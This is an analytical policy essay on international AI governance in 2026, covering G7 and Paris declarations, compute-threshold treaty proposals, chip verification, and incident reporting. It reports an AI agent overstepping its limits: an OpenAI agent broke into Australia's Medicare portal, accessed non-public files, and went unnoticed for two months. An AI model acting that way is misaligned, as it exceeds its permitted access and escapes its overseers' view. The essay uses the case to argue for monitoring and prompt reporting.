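On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Neither theory covers this kind of power in much depth. Lawfare gives the dates in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

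Three days after the order, the G7 leaders met in Evian and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Their texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, even though the OECD had updated its questionnaire only weeks before. America's allies had compatible rules but still had to negotiate over whether they would get the models at all.

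The EU can fine a developer or restrict its model on the European market. A restriction also hurts European users, and the model remains available elsewhere. The American government has jurisdiction over an American developer's offices, staff and computers, and it can cut off foreign customers without asking their regulators. A developer's home government therefore has more leverage than the EU over whether a model is released. The EU has done better on disclosure, since most of the big American developers signed its Code of Practice while their own federal government required nothing comparable.

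But a government with leverage won't necessarily use it for safety. It can use export controls to keep a dangerous model away from attackers, or to reward friendly countries and punish others. It can also decline to use its power. In late September, AI companies signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026) describes the agreement as "moral", and Le Monde Informatique's *Les géants de la tech et Trump signent un accord* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies involved. Within four months, the same government had forced a company to withdraw models and accepted companies' promises to police themselves.

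The binding American disclosure rules come from the states, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The United States also has leverage only over American companies and the technology they supply, so it has no comparable control over what DeepSeek releases.

Crum sees American power influencing Brussels too. Washington objected loudly to the EU's digital rules, some European companies and politicians joined in, and by 2025 the Commission was considering a pause in applying the AI Act. Much of the pressure was European, so the United States alone doesn't account for the Omnibus. Still, the EU was supposed to export its rules to the United States, and instead it changed its own timetable partly in response to American objections.

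### What governments agreed in autumn 2026

By September some ministers wanted more than compatible rules. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had talked to his counterparts about setting up an organisation for AI safety. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes how Canada and the United Kingdom renewed a partnership on 13 October to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations. Joint testing could do more for interoperability than another set of principles, because governments that run a test together have a reason to trust the result.

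The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, and the United States took part along with the other members, the EU and the OECD. Akinai, citing the Japanese government's provisional translation of the chair's statement, reports that ministers discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before release. The statement calls for coordinated sharing of information about risks and incidents. It names existing bodies for the practical work, including an international network of government AI evaluators, the main standards organisations and the OECD, with developers cooperating voluntarily. It builds on the Hiroshima Process and on the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' *G7 Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), adopted in May.

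The optional high-level group would have the modest job of connecting four G7 channels that already deal with parts of the problem: working groups on digital technology and on cybersecurity, a group of cyber experts from finance ministries and central banks, and a cyber group under the foreign ministries. It would also do this when a serious and fast-moving development in frontier AI affects several of them at once. That could save time in a crisis, but nothing Akinai reports would give the group power over a developer. Akinai adds that reusing existing bodies suits Japan, which can contribute the process it started rather than compete to design a new one.

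Three weeks later, France secured stronger language from fewer governments. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris declaration on 9 November, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Canada and France were the only G7 countries to sign. Four civil society organisations also signed, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere. The first signatories did not include Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI or any Chinese developer. The declaration remains open to others.

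The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or weapons. They agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, which would address the biggest gap in the Hiroshima reports. They also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms.

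The governments published slightly different texts. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification" as the areas needing urgent results. The Canadian version omits verification from that list but keeps the commitment to third-party evaluation.

The French safety centre CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement, Stanciuc reports. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs classifies it as a "diplomatic statement" in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which fairly describes its legal weight. The declaration's promise of strict compliance also depends on national authorities having strict standards. The United States, which has more power than any other country over development at OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign.

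## Why do critics want binding international rules, and would such rules work?

Critics want binding international rules mainly because a dangerous model could do much of its harm outside the country that regulates its developer, so that country's government has too little reason to demand expensive safeguards, even if its laws are compatible with other countries' laws. Binding rules could correct this if the United States and China accepted them and inspectors could check that developers complied. Neither country has agreed to such rules, and inspectors can now check only part of what they would need to.

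### Who pays for a safeguard, and who benefits

In an invented example, a safeguard costs a developer's home country 10 and prevents expected harm (the size of the harm times its probability) of 40 worldwide. Only 20% of that harm, or 8, would fall on the home country. A government that counts only domestic harm would reject the safeguard because 8 is less than 10, even though the world as a whole would gain 30.

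Compatible paperwork doesn't change where the harm falls, so it could change the decision about the safeguard only by making the safeguard cheaper. Duplicated paperwork would have to account for more than a fifth of the safeguard's cost. National law would be enough if more than 25% of the harm fell at home, because 25% of the total harm of 40 equals the safeguard's cost of 10.

Suppose that five countries each host such a developer, and that the harm from each developer spreads evenly over all five. If every country adopts the safeguard, each pays 10 and avoids 40. But any one country would do slightly better by dropping out while the others comply, since it would save 10 and suffer only 8 more in harm. A penalty above 2 would make dropping out unprofitable if inspectors caught every violation. If they caught only one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 20, so a treaty with weak verification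 needs severe penalties.

In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024) also argue, without giving figures, that because the risks cross borders, governments may be unable to protect even their own citizens unless they cooperate.

The spillover argument is weaker for the worst outcomes. A government that believed a loss of control over AI could kill everyone would have ample reason to prevent it for its own citizens' sake. The United States has about 4% of the world's people but produces about a quarter of its output, so its share of the harm from a smaller disaster could be well below 25% or close to it, depending on whether one counts lives or economic losses.

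Competition may hold such a government back instead. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, list competitive pressure between states among the reasons researchers prefer international agreements to domestic regulation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. Even a joint American and Chinese pause would probably gain only a couple of years unless the two countries enforced it elsewhere. Compatible G7 laws have the same weakness, because G7 governments have little say over what a Chinese developer trains.

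### Would other rules have helped Australia?

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records. Kobie (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, a delay that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called "way too long".

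Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) compiles a timeline from press reports and OpenAI's account. OpenAI noticed the breach in mid-August, about two months after it happened, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity. It then investigated for almost four weeks before emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia, the agency responsible, read the email the next day but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

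Voluntary reporting did not prevent this, because the Hiroshima Process sets no deadline for reporting incidents and a yearly questionnaire is too infrequent to give timely warning.

If a compulsory rule had required developers to report within 72 hours of discovery, the Australian government would have learned of the breach about three weeks sooner. Australia could have passed such a rule alone. Compatible rules in several countries would have helped only if they counted this breach as an incident and required the regulator that received the report to warn the country affected. Otherwise, a developer could report promptly to an office in New York without Australia being told. A treaty could require states to give each other that warning.

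But no reporting rule would have shortened the two months in which OpenAI itself didn't know. Shortening them would have required better monitoring of the agent while it was running, which either a treaty or an American law could mandate. The case therefore supports compulsory reporting across borders more clearly than it supports a treaty on how developers train models.

### Common standards with penalties

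The mildest remedy is to make common standards enforceable. At the G7's Evian summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body that would work with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer with two changes: governments and civil society should help write the standards, and companies should have to follow them.

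The precedents come from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that fail to meet them risk a blacklist that cuts them off from business abroad. National regulators enforce Basel III, a set of capital requirements for banks that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The Basel Committee, which wrote those requirements, dates from 1974, when central bank governors from the Group of Ten countries founded it. Brookings mistakenly credits G7 leaders with creating it after the 2008 crisis. Because the committee already had more than 30 years' experience when it wrote Basel III, the agreement is a poor guide to how quickly governments could set up an equivalent for AI.

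The Brookings proposal is also mostly about competition, such as whether smaller firms can get computing power. To reduce catastrophic risk, governments would have to write quite different standards and enforce them in a similar way.

Robert Trager and co-authors designed such a scheme for AI safety in 2023. An international body would certify countries rather than companies, by checking whether each country's regulation met a minimum standard. Certified countries would restrict trade with uncertified ones, including trade in AI chips and products made with AI. In the invented example, a country would save 2 by dropping out, so it would stay in if it expected to lose more than 2 in trade.

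The main objection is that few governments could carry out this threat against the United States or China, the countries that matter most, though most could cut off a small state that sheltered a reckless developer. Defenders can reply that the United States could enforce the rules, since its companies design most of the leading chips. That helps only if the US government supports the scheme, and there would still be nobody to penalise the United States itself.

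### A treaty that attaches conditions to training

Scholefield and colleagues propose a stronger remedy, a "conditional" treaty that would let developers train models above a set compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's management and information security. An international network of government AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

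Training compute is a convenient first filter because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. But there is no agreement on where to set the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed earlier treaty proposals, including ones by the researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, and by the campaign group PauseAI. The lowest and highest starting thresholds in these proposals differ by a factor of 10,000.

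| Proposal or law | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | Regulation |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 | Development only by a multinational consortium |
| Bilge | 10^23 | Development only in a joint international laboratory |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10^25 | Ban |
| Trager and co-authors | 10^24 | Regulation |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | Regulation |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Extra duties for "systemic risk" |
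| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban |

The main objection to the conditional treaty is that auditors would have to decide whether a model was safe enough to continue, and evaluations can't yet establish that. Small changes to a prompt can alter the results, and nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance. As Scholefield and colleagues note, the British AI Security Institute has itself warned that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

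The effect of an inconclusive test therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to give positive evidence of safety, so an inconclusive test would stop the project. Another researcher, Righetti, expects that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, in which case the same test would let the project continue. Righetti suggests designing tests that would persuade sceptics, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts to make a bioweapon. As long as most results remain inconclusive, the burden of proof would probably affect developers more than the exact threshold would.

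### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think auditing is not enough because nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades.

Their example rules would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which the ban would start. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones at anywhere near the present scale.

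To enforce this, the coalition would find existing AI chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Violators would face sanctions and visa bans at first, and possibly stronger action to disrupt their projects.

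The obvious objection is that such a halt would give up many benefits to avoid a danger whose size experts dispute. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more risk than governments accept in fields such as nuclear power, and that the agreement would still permit safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Their argument is persuasive if 10% is roughly right, but a government that thinks the chance is one in 100,000 will prefer a weaker remedy.

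### What inspectors could and couldn't detect

A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Smaller sites are a bigger problem. An H100 at half its peak speed, using 8-bit arithmetic, performs about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so a single hidden cluster of that size is not much of a threat to the ban. Fifty such clusters, costing around $25 million in total, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks if they worked together perfectly. Slow connections between sites would make this take considerably longer, but inspectors would still have to look for many small sites as well as a few big ones.

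They would also have to work out what declared chips were doing, because the proposed halt would allow running existing models but ban training large new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually reveal the difference with fewer intrusive inspections. Until then, they expect inspectors to need continuous physical access. The United States and China might therefore have to let a rival's inspectors into data centres that also do commercially or militarily sensitive work.

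Counting chips reveals little about how a model behaves. Inspectors in OpenAI's data centres in June might have confirmed that the company was running a permitted experiment and still missed the agent entering the Medicare portal.

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute limit would also gradually permit the models it was meant to prevent. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had previously taken 9 × 10^24, almost the EU's threshold.

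One reply is to keep lowering the limit. Miotti and Wasil would have treaty members review it in Geneva at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, have suggested revising such limits as often as every couple of months, which would require governments to delegate the revisions to a technical body. But a limit that keeps falling eventually covers computers owned by universities and ordinary companies, and inspectors can't watch them all.

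For this reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms. They think verification is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. But verifying that nobody has developed a better algorithm is much harder than verifying that nobody has built a data centre, and would intrude much more on ordinary science.

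### Is it too early to build an institution?

The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that building institutions early fails politically. This could easily happen with AI. If governments set up an agency before the most powerful governments feel they need it, they may give it a weak mandate and later point to its existence when critics ask for more. They could already use the Hiroshima Process this way, given how little its voluntary reports reveal.

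Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. But they argue that verification will become harder as chips spread and algorithms improve, so by the time governments want an agreement, they might no longer be able to enforce one. They suggest preparing a text now and introducing it in stages.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because governments can develop ways to track chips, agree on tests and warn one another about incidents without first founding an agency. This work would be useful even if no treaty followed, and it would help governments conclude one sooner if a serious accident changed opinion in Washington or Beijing. An agency without access to developers would achieve less and use up political goodwill.

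Even a powerful agency could be slow. Scher and colleagues would let a small executive council, initially just the United States and China, run the agreement so that the agreement could adapt quickly. Other countries might reasonably resent rules that two rivals control.

An agency might also come to serve the companies it oversees, since many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to inspect them work for the developers. Brookings expects companies to favour purely technical standards, which would look like accountability without providing much. Scholefield and colleagues propose a network of national institutes, which offers some protection because a company would have to win over several of them, though the institutes may also disagree and delay each other.

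### What governments have put forward

By early December 2026, no government had committed to any of these remedies. Leaders had mostly asked others to act or to consider acting.

The broadest text is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which leaders published on 21 September. The official version (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries among them. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed a day later.

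The signatories make no pledge of their own, but call on companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, although only governments can require testing by law. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, which might have helped Australia, one of the signatories. The leaders ask UN members only to "explore creating" an institution similar to the agency that critics want, which could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

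Canada has been more specific about what a new body might do. BNN Bloomberg reports that the safety organisation its AI minister raised with G7 counterparts in September would be a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release. Prime Minister Mark Carney had compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot force countries to follow its recommendations. The ministers discussed the idea but did not reach an agreement, and a board like that would still depend on national laws to block a release.

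At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Secretary-General has no power to require states to adopt these proposals.

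Participants in Barbados also wanted shared regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. Strict compute governance could allow such pools if inspectors monitored them, but it would be hard to persuade those countries to join a treaty that offered them only restrictions.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain, which had not joined the September Call at its launch, would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, so Britain can at least put the proposal to both. So far the compact is only a negotiating aim, and neither government has promised to accept independent checks.
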